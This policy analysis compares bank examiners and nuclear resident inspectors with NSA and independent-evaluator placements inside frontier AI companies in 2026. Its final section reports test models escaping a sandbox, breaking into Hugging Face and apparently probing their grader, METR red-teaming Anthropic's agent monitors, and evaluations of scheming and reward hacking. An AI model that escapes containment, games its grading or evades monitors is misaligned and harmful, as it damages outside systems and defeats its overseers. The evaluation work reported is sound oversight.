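The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own them. According to the OCC's *2008 Annual Report*, its large and midsize banks by then had teams of resident examiners who worked full-time on a single bank. Smaller banks had visiting examiners. In 2013 the OCC's large-bank programme had about 620 examiners, roughly four times as many people as the NRC's entire resident programme had in 2022.

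Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and requires them to report fully to the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). According to the OCC (2014), on-site examiners have "unrestricted, real-time access" to the bank's management information systems and can speak to its managers face to face. They do not have to ask the bank to choose and send the relevant documents, so they are less exposed to the delays that affected the Huawei centre.

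Some American banks had more than 100 examiners from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, whereas regulators in some other large economies assigned fewer than ten to a comparable bank. An outside review published by the OCC (2013) found no evidence that, beyond some minimum, supervision improved in proportion to the number of examiners. A small team of officials in an AI company may likewise do most of the good that a large one would, which matters because experts in AI security are scarce.

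### The one-year bar on joining a supervised bank

In 2004 Congress restricted the jobs senior bank examiners can take when they leave (12 U.S.C. 1820(k)). For one year they may not knowingly accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from a bank they examined or a company that controls it. If an examiner breaks the rule, the regulator must seek an order removing that person, according to the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005). The OCC's version of the rule was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 4.74 One-year post-employment restrictions*.

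This rule is stricter than section 207, the general rule for former officials, because it stops people from taking a job. But it applies only to someone who was the bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 4.75 Waivers* (2012). An examiner who moves to other work a little over ten months before resigning can therefore join the bank immediately. The Federal Reserve's definition of a senior examiner, on eCFR, requires that the work be a substantial part of the person's duties and involve routine contact with the bank's staff. A specialist who spends three weeks studying a bank's cyber defences would probably not meet this definition, though they may know exactly where the bank is weakest.

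A former examiner can also avoid the bar by joining a rival bank, or a consultancy that serves the bank they examined. The FDIC's rules for savings associations count someone as a consultant only if they work directly on matters for the institution (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The head of the agency can waive the bar for a particular person by certifying that the waiver will not harm the integrity of the agency's supervision.

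A year's wait makes it harder for a bank to reward a lenient examiner right away, but it does little about the more ordinary temptation to be lenient in the hope of working in banking some day. Examiners with that hope have a reason to avoid seeming difficult, because the whole industry can hear about it. The wait may still be worth requiring, since it at least stops a bank from hiring an examiner who is in the middle of examining it.

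### What happened at the New York Fed

The best-known evidence of capture comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, reviewed what the bank should learn from the financial crisis. His report said a number of people believed supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks", and so had been less aggressive in finding and following up on problems. A footnote quoted one supervisor: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

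Senior officers at the New York Fed asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused. He recalled that they "didn't give an argument" and "were embarrassed", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of an article by the news organisation ProPublica.

Beim relied on interviews, so his report shows what supervisors believed about their workplace, not how many problems they missed. But they knew the work well and had little to gain from criticising the place where they did it. The remark about three weeks also doesn't fit well with the usual explanation of capture, that examiners become lenient as they gradually make friends at the bank, because three weeks is little time to make friends. If friendships were the cause, moving examiners every few years should help. But the supervisor may have joined a team that was already deferential, in which case newcomers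 would learn the habit from colleagues, however often examiners moved.

Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed employee, made a similar complaint. She had worked on the team supervising Goldman Sachs, where the Fed had offices, and secretly recorded meetings she attended. She said the Fed had fired her for following Beim's recommendations when it had not followed them itself. The recordings supported the claim that the Fed's culture had not changed, according to the ProPublica and NPR stories described in CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014). The New York Fed strongly denied this.

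Segarra was in a dispute with her former employer, and one person's recordings cannot show how every team behaved. But they are stronger evidence than recollections in one respect, because listeners can hear what supervisors said. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570*, a senator said that former employees had come forward with "troubling reports" about the Fed's examination teams, and that New York seemed to be back to business as usual.

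### The outside review of the Comptroller

In 2013 the OCC asked current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, led by a former International Monetary Fund official, to review how it supervised larger banks. The five reviewers read the agency's documents and samples of its examiners' work. They spent just over a week on site, where they met OCC staff, another American regulator, and the managers and board members of two large banks. They said the exercise did not allow in-depth analysis.

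The reviewers thought working in the bank improved examiners' contact with its managers but reduced their contact with examiners at other banks. The agency already moved the examiner in charge of each bank every five years, but some junior staff stayed at the same bank for many years. These staff could "get stale" and become too familiar with middle managers, which created "perceptions of regulatory capture". The reviewers did not identify an examiner who had gone easy on a bank.

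It also described how an examiner who has seen only one bank may assume that its controls are adequate, because the examiner has nothing to compare them with. This can happen even to an honest examiner with no friends at the bank. It could easily happen in AI security too, where there are few frontier companies and an official might know only one.

The reviewers advised the OCC to move most resident examiners into shared agency offices and keep the resident programme "on a much smaller scale". The OCC partly agreed, and said in May 2014 that it would gradually reduce the number of examiners on site but not the number assigned to each bank. A group of specialists who compared risks across banks would grow from 21 people to 100, partly by taking staff from the resident teams. Large-bank examiners in cities with more than one large bank would also move to a different bank every five years.

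According to the OCC (2016), a follow-up review judged that supervision of large and midsize banks had become more effective over three years. The review reported that the specialists now had real influence over the plans for each bank and could challenge the examiners in charge. Three of the five reviewers had also worked on the first report, so they were partly judging their own advice. Many of the changes were also too recent to show whether they worked.

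The two reviews also suggest that severe penalties, as well as friendship, can make examiners lenient. American regulators rate banks from 1, the best, to 5, and some downgrades trigger automatic legal restrictions. OCC staff said in 2013 that some examiners hesitated to lower a borderline bank from 2 to 3 because they thought the consequences too harsh for what they had found.

Examiners also found it easier to identify problems than to get banks to fix them. The number of unresolved "matters requiring attention", the OCC's formal notices of weaknesses, had risen significantly at large banks since 2005. Examiners may have become stricter or banks slower to respond, but the rise shows that legal powers do not guarantee prompt fixes.

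None of this evidence measures leniency directly. A better test would compare the ratings that long-serving examiners and newcomers gave to the same bank, and see which ratings best predicted later losses. Researchers could also check whether examiners who later took jobs in banking had issued fewer criticisms in their last year as examiners.

### Whether a supervisor can also give advice

An NRC resident inspector who tells a plant's operators about a safety problem helps the plant as a good consultant would. The resident is nonetheless a supervisor, because the plant cannot refuse the inspection or ask the resident to keep the problem quiet, and the NRC may take enforcement action if the problem is serious enough. Bank examiners are in a similar position. Anthropic has likened its outside evaluators to resident bank examiners, but those evaluators work at the company by agreement.

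Many companies want advice from their supervisors. Bankers told the 2013 reviewers that they valued close, frequent contact with examiners and wanted to hear more about how other banks managed risk. The reviewers thought examiners should tell a bank where it was relatively weak or strong, without setting absolute standards. An examiner who has seen six banks can tell one of them that it gives too many people access to its payment system, without naming the other five. An examiner who has spent eight years in the same bank may be easier to talk to, but has much less to compare it with and so can give worse advice.

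Companies find it harder to trust an embedded official when they do not yet know how bad a problem is. Suppose a security chief notices strange activity on a server and suspects, without proof, that an employee is copying model weights. A security liaison might help work out what happened. An inspector might be equally able to help, but would have to consider whether to report the incident and could not honestly promise to keep secret anything the law might require them to disclose. The company's lawyers would probably want to see every message to the inspector first.

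Advice can also compromise later supervision. If a company adopts an examiner's recommendation on how to control access, the examiner will be reluctant to conclude a year later that it does not work. An examiner can probably still explain rules, point out weaknesses and compare a company with its peers, but designing the company's defences and hearing about problems in confidence are better left to someone else. The OCC's specialists are a partial model for dealing with an examiner's reluctance to find fault with their own advice, because they work outside the resident team and can question its judgement.

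### Changes since 2025

Bank regulators have recently been narrowing what examiners do. In January 2026 the OCC stopped requiring examination activities at community banks that only its own policies had mandated, although these banks still have a full on-site examination in each cycle (OCC, *Bulletin 2025-24*, 2025). Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller, told Congress in June that the agency had also limited how many workdays an examination could take, and presented this as relief for small banks (Gould, *Statement of Jonathan V. Gould*, 2026). In September he announced limits on how many days examiners can spend at the banks they oversee (Sanneh, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*, 2026). Such limits would matter more to a resident team than to a visiting one, because a resident team's main advantage is being there every day.

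The OCC and the FDIC also told examiners in August to concentrate on material financial risks and look back less at past conduct (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* explains that the new standards restrain supervisory warnings and enforcement, and steer examiners away from concerns about process and documentation. There is a reasonable case for this, because an examiner can waste a lot of a bank's time on paperwork. But much of security is process. A badly kept list of who can copy a company's model weights does no harm until someone steals the weights, and an examiner under similar instructions might have to leave it alone.

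The Federal Reserve is also reorganising, dividing bank supervision into five regions with one leader each, and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. A regional leader might notice if one team had become too deferential to its bank, but a leader who was too deferential would affect far more banks than one team would.

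In September 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules under an executive order to modernise. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the changes would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants, and the agency wants to remove outdated requirements and gain flexibility. The NRC's June instructions for fuel facilities, however, kept the night inspections and inspectors' yearly week at another site.

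The banking changes show that a supervisor's practical power can shrink while the statute stays the same. Examiners kept their legal right to look at everything, but their agencies gave them less time to look and fewer grounds to object. A company that dislikes its inspectors can therefore lobby the head of the agency, who is easier to persuade than Congress.

Another recent change favours on-site examination. In July 2026 the bank regulators said they would restrict the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination information, partly by reviewing it at the bank, and would tell banks within 72 hours if such data was compromised (Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). AI companies have the same reason to prefer on-site review. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would be very useful to a spy, and if an official reads it in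 the company's office, the government does not hold another copy that could be compromised.

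## The NSA and frontier AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the NSA had several roles in its dealings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It used AI companies' models, took a leading part in testing new ones, offered protection from foreign spies and reportedly asked all three companies to stop a line of research. The agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. He is therefore responsible for breaking into foreign networks as well as helping American companies protect their own.

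### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

By April the NSA was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 40 organisations. It named 12 of them, and the NSA was not one of the 12. Anthropic reported that the model could build a complete attack on a complex Linux system in under a day for less than $2,000. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that the model was the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

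In early June the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations (summarised in Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). The engineers were "forward-deployed", the industry's term for staff who work at a customer's site to adapt a product to the customer's needs. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for infiltrating networks in countries such as China or Iran. The newspaper could not establish whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and customised the model. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

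An Anthropic engineer who installs the model and shows NSA analysts how to use it is doing roughly what any supplier's technician does. But an engineer who sits with the analysts while they look for a way into a foreign ministry's network, and adjusts the model when it gets stuck, is helping to spy. That engineer would also learn who the target was and could not tell anyone at Anthropic, including the managers who decide what the company's models may be used for.

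Like Industry 100, the arrangement brought company staff into an agency. But the engineers apparently came to make their employer's product work, which is closer to consultancy than to secondment. The published accounts do not cover who paid them, who set their tasks, how long they were to stay or what they could take back to Anthropic. The last point matters because engineers who see a model fail at real espionage learn something valuable for building the next one.

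### A supplier the Pentagon had banned

The Defense Department, the NSA's parent, was trying to stop working with Anthropic at the time. Axios traced the dispute to contract talks earlier in the year. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude model for "all lawful purposes", while the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. In February the department moved to cut Anthropic off and to make its suppliers do the same. It labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court.

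The label led to a purchasing ban across the department, and the president ordered the Pentagon to drop Claude by August. The NSA relied on Anthropic's tools and, according to Paganini, could keep working with the company because of an explicit exemption. In May an appeals court considered the label, which the government defended by arguing that the company's tools endangered national security. One judge had seen no evidence that Anthropic acted in bad faith, but the court seemed inclined to leave the label in place.

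Some defence officials told Axios that the dispute proved the military could not count on Anthropic when it needed the company, which Anthropic denies. Having six engineers at the NSA would be fairly good evidence against that charge, though Anthropic could also withdraw them. In late June, however, it was the government that cut back. Parts of the NSA lost access to another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. An embedded team can quickly lose its usefulness because of a dispute in which it has no part.

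The NSA, which attacks networks, had Mythos Preview before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian organizations such as hospitals and water companies defend theirs. In April CISA did not have the model, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what it could do, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026). Axios could not tell whether the reason was turmoil at CISA, which the administration had been shrinking.

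### Early access to new models

In June the president signed a national security memo that called for deeper partnerships with AI companies. It also told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Executive Order 14409 invited companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models.

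The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, had previously done most of the government's public work on testing models. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) defended the centre's staff as a "trusted resource" for the leading companies and cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House was reining the centre in. By August the NSA had a key role in the new testing programme. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba described extensive talks with leading developers but did not say which were taking part.

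The change is defensible because the NSA has far more people who know how to attack a network than a small standards office does, and it can compare a model's methods with classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models. That seems too strong, since the Commerce Department's centre was reportedly testing Mythos in April.

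An official who spends a month testing whether a model can break into a network also learns how to use it for that purpose, which is a problem for the company that supplied it. Testing a model and learning to use it were already hard to separate in June, when a US official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised exercise, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. The exercise tested both the model and the government's defences, and the government clearly gained from it. But a company that hands over a model for a safety check might want to know whether the same copy will later go to the people who run operations.

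The scheme may also be less voluntary than the order makes it sound. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approved of it. The article names no model or official, so it is weak evidence for such a large claim. If it is right, a company that declines to share a model early has to wonder what the government will do when the model is ready for release.

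Senator Mark Warner's bill S.5061 would require companies to give the government access to their models. But with a published law, companies would know what the government may demand and could challenge the law in court. Neither the order nor the bill would necessarily place officials inside companies, and access to a model alone reveals little about how well the company protects it.

### Protection from foreign spies

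The NSA was offering to protect AI companies well before 2026. In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then its director, announced an AI Security Center that would help industry "understand the threats against their intellectual property", according to The Washington Times (2023). It would be part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, through which the NSA works with private firms. A year later the Collaboration Center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies, and its head, Kristina Walter, told The Washington Times (2024) that it was forming a smaller number of partnerships with key AI companies.

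Some of the NSA's help to AI companies is public. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so the copier needs only an account and many questions. A published warning probably works reasonably well against distillation, because companies can look for the same patterns of questions in their own logs. It works much less well against spies inside a company, because the agency can hardly publish the name of an employee whom a foreign service is trying to recruit.

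On 8 December the NSA described a closer relationship with the AI companies. It said foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" and that it was collaborating with the companies on a common defence, according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The agency did not say how the collaboration worked, how many staff it had assigned, what they had told the companies or whether they had stopped anyone. It was also responding to unwelcome press reports that week, so it had a reason to present itself as the companies' protector.

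The NSA's statement, the companies' joint statement of 5 December and the press reports on Mythos, model testing and cryptography do not mention any serving government staff stationed in an AI company. The only reported placements were of Anthropic engineers in government offices. Because the NSA is so secretive, the lack of reports is weaker evidence that there were no government placements than it would be for a more open agency. The dealings over cryptography stayed out of the press for months, and an official working with a company's security team would be easier to hide than a halt in research at three companies.

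### The request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help break it. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies and the administration had been in talks since the summer.

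On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Three days later Reuters reported that Google had paused too. Its two anonymous sources said that Google's work had stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

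In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave their own account, saying that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods. They announced no pause and, in what reads like a polite objection, cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

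The White House promoted the statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

The NSA said on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". But it did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. Both accounts could be true, because an official who asked companies to stop work on one branch of mathematics while their other work continued might sincerely deny slowing technology down. The NSA probably did make the request, since the anonymous sources of several news organisations agree that it did and the agency has not contradicted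 them on this point.

The agency was also considering something more lasting. According to Reuters, it had shown the companies proposed rules under which:

- people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work;
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking;
- companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

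Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them. Governments have often demanded clearances from contractors but rarely from people doing theoretical science. The companies also employ foreign experts, who would seldom qualify for a clearance. One source said the government might classify some of these experts' own work, and they would then be barred from reading it.

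Opinion in the industry was divided. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that large companies and independent experts argued that controls would damage national security.

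Soghoian is probably right about a permanent ban, but less clearly right about a short one. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will presumably take longer. Until then, anyone who stole the findings could use them, so a few months of secrecy have some value. But one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause, and pointed to estimates that China's models are only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead.

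The request for a pause might have been easier to judge if it had come from an agency with no other business at the companies. It was formally a request, but a company would think hard before refusing the NSA, which is also a customer, tests the companies' unreleased models, and knows which foreign spies are targeting their staff.

### Former intelligence officers on the payroll

Frontier AI companies have also hired people from the CIA and the FBI. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after stepping down as NSA director. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in August 2025, whose members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, the former head of the NSA's cybersecurity work.

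Frontier AI companies have also adopted security measures that would be familiar to an intelligence officer, such as walling off offices where staff do sensitive work. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection. While OpenAI was developing one model, only staff it had admitted to the project could discuss it in shared office space.

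Former officers can advise on such measures as well as serving ones, and possibly better, because they have more time and a reason to stay. Someone who spent twenty years recruiting foreign scientists knows what a recruitment attempt looks like, such as a generous invitation to a suspiciously small conference. The company can also speak freely to a former officer, who works for it and has no agency to report to.

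Even with a current clearance, the former officer lacks the latest intelligence. Suppose an engineer at an AI company gets a friendly message from a stranger who turns out to have an odd employment history. The former officer can say that it looks bad, but a serving officer can also ask the home agency whether it knows the name, and perhaps get an answer the same afternoon that the company is allowed to use. The agency can also correct a serving officer whose knowledge is out of date, while a former officer goes on giving advice based on how a foreign service worked in 2023.

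Former and serving officers both have divided loyalties. A former officer may own shares in the company and has little reason to tell the government about an embarrassing breach. A serving officer has good reason to report it, but might also tell the government things the company would rather keep private, such as what its next model can do. Directors and council members are even further from the work. Nakasone can ask OpenAI's managers whether they have dealt with insider threats, but board members don't read the access logs themselves.

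### When the NSA would rather not fix a flaw

Suppose the NSA did lend an analyst to an AI company's security team, and the analyst finds a flaw in the company's server management software that would let an intruder reach the model weights. A foreign defence ministry runs the same software. The company wants the software's maker to fix the flaw immediately, but the analyst's colleagues at the NSA may want it left alone because it would let them read the ministry's files.

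An agency that only defended networks would not have this difficulty. The NSA cannot easily solve it by telling only the company. The company could switch off the affected feature, but its engineers would want to know why, and the explanation would reveal the flaw to them. If the analyst kept quiet, the company would stay exposed to any other spy who found the flaw. It would also have been safer with a less well-informed embedded expert, who could have reported the flaw.

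In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool, widely attributed to the NSA, that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency had reportedly used the flaw for years before it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch only a month before the leak. In May other attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals that had not yet installed the patch. Later that year the White House published rules under which several agencies, including the NSA, weigh together whether to disclose a newly found flaw. A company hosting an NSA analyst would not take part in that decision.

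With models like Mythos, the NSA must choose far more often between getting a flaw fixed and keeping it to use against foreign networks. By June, organisations with access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Paganini, and Anthropic's own scan of 1,000 open-source projects had found an estimated 6,202 more. The NSA tried the model on its own systems, then began testing Microsoft's, before exploring offensive uses, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The public does not know what the agency did with any flaws it found in Microsoft's products. Anthropic's engineers at the agency might know but be unable to tell Microsoft, even though Anthropic runs a programme to get such flaws fixed.

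The cryptography episode is some evidence on the other side. On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to move quickly to stronger encryption, citing what AI companies had privately told it. It did so sooner than the companies had expected, even though a code-breaking agency has an obvious reason to keep quiet about a weakness in the internet's encryption. The NSA seems to have put defence first, at least in the end. But it had known about the companies' progress for some time, possibly since the summer. Its proposed right to a first look at new findings would give it a similar head start every time, and outsiders cannot check how it uses that time.

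Rudd told the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) that the NSA and Cyber Command have "distinct but complementary missions" and that their intelligence and defence work must be coordinated. This is reasonable for the government, since people who know how to break into systems are good at spotting weak defences. A company would want less coordination. It could ask for an analyst from the NSA's cybersecurity staff with no offensive duties. Before the analyst arrived, it could also ask the agency to promise in writing to disclose any flaw found at the company. The NSA might well refuse to make that promise. An agency with no hacking mission, such as CISA, could make it easily but would know less about foreign spies. Britain's NCSC would face the same question as the NSA, because its parent, GCHQ, also spies on foreign networks.

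## Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though they come from nonprofits and private companies rather than government. They carry out embedded assessments, which give them employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. Most of them study whether the company's own models might do harm rather than trying to catch foreign spies. Their work is still the closest existing parallel to a government placement in a frontier AI company, because the companies have had to decide what an outsider may see, copy and publish.

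Until recently, evaluators mostly tested a model from outside, through an online interface, before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) agrees with Apollo Research that such tests are not enough. That argument became harder to dismiss in 2026, when models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems.

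### Three weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff use AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, and the company uses software to monitor those agents for harmful behaviour. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of this monitoring (attacking it with permission to find weaknesses).

METR (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. The exercise also produced a small set of tests, along with records of covert attacks by agents. METR expected these to help Anthropic improve the monitoring.

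Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's engineers had that knowledge but had apparently missed them. Finding them seems to have taken both inside access and a person who could work on nothing else for three weeks.

The pilot was small, with one person examining part of the monitoring. METR's account does not mention any test of whether Anthropic's staff reviewed the resulting alerts and acted on them. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some METR staff saw even a redacted version. Restricting access was sensible because the report lists weaknesses, but it meant most of the evaluator's colleagues could not fully check the work.

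These three weeks of testing were closer to help than to supervision. Anthropic agreed to the test and received the results, and METR could not require the company to fix anything.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to contain them, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the models' behaviour on site.

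The evaluators planned to stay for two days but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits so they could address limitations in earlier versions of their report. They asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing and requested a more complete set of transcripts than it first supplied.

The evaluators still could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, so they worked from records that OpenAI had supplied. The incident was also so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

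They nonetheless concluded that one of the models' main motives was to understand how the scorer, the program that graded their work, had been built. A network log can show where an intruder went, but it would not reveal this motive. Knowing the motive also helps with prevention, because if a company only repaired the sandbox, its models would still have a reason to look for another way out.

OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate. It said the incident had temporarily slowed model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Each pilot took place because the company involved agreed to it, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to invite evaluators when they expect favourable findings. The investigation at OpenAI is some evidence against that worry, but it began only after the models had attacked another company.

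### METR's standing team at Anthropic

In September Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an embedded team "ongoing access". Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees had started work by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

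According to a Ukrainian press report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

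Three weeks after the announcement, METR publicly disagreed in part with Anthropic, its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR would probably have left out the second finding if it had been afraid of losing its place at Anthropic.

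METR's heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published the same day, is less reassuring. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable, since competitors would want to know which uses of AI save the most research time. But METR acknowledged that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers most need to see evidence when experts could reasonably disagree about what it means. Both reports came out under broader redaction terms than those announced in October. A later report under the narrower terms would be a better test of the arrangement.

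METR is unusually well placed to stay independent. It says that by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can meet Anthropic's condition that evaluators not depend on the company financially. A smaller evaluator might find that condition much harder to meet. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

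### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Each has an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

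Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, including by sabotaging the training of a successor. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Transluce has a narrower task. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the grading instead of doing the job.

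Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the scheme falls short of Altman's pledge. He seems right about the wording of the pledge, because an employee who assesses risk can follow a problem from one team to another, while an assessor with a fixed scope may have to stop. The pilots could still lead to wider access if OpenAI is satisfied with them.

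Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, and soon used it. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Without this right, a report that found no problems could be taken as evidence that the models were safe, even if the evaluators had not seen enough to find any.

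### Choices about access, length and timing

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, describe seven choices that a company and an evaluator should make before an assessment begins: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, when they come, how long they stay, the terms of the contract, what they publish and whom they alert to a serious problem.

They recommend that embedded assessments start with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on those agents and the alignment of the models. As far as they know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of the security controls. They mention protecting model weights only as a possible later subject. The evaluators' experience therefore does not show whether a company would let an outsider examine its defences against theft, as a government security expert would need to do.

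The paper recommends that evaluators learn from systems, people and documents, so that they can use each source to correct the others. Suppose a company's written policy is that an engineer will review every serious alert within a day. The log shows that three alerts waited for a week, and the engineer explains that nobody covers the holidays. An evaluator who had seen only the policy would have given the company a good mark. The paper also recommends that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a company give its reasons when it refuses a request.

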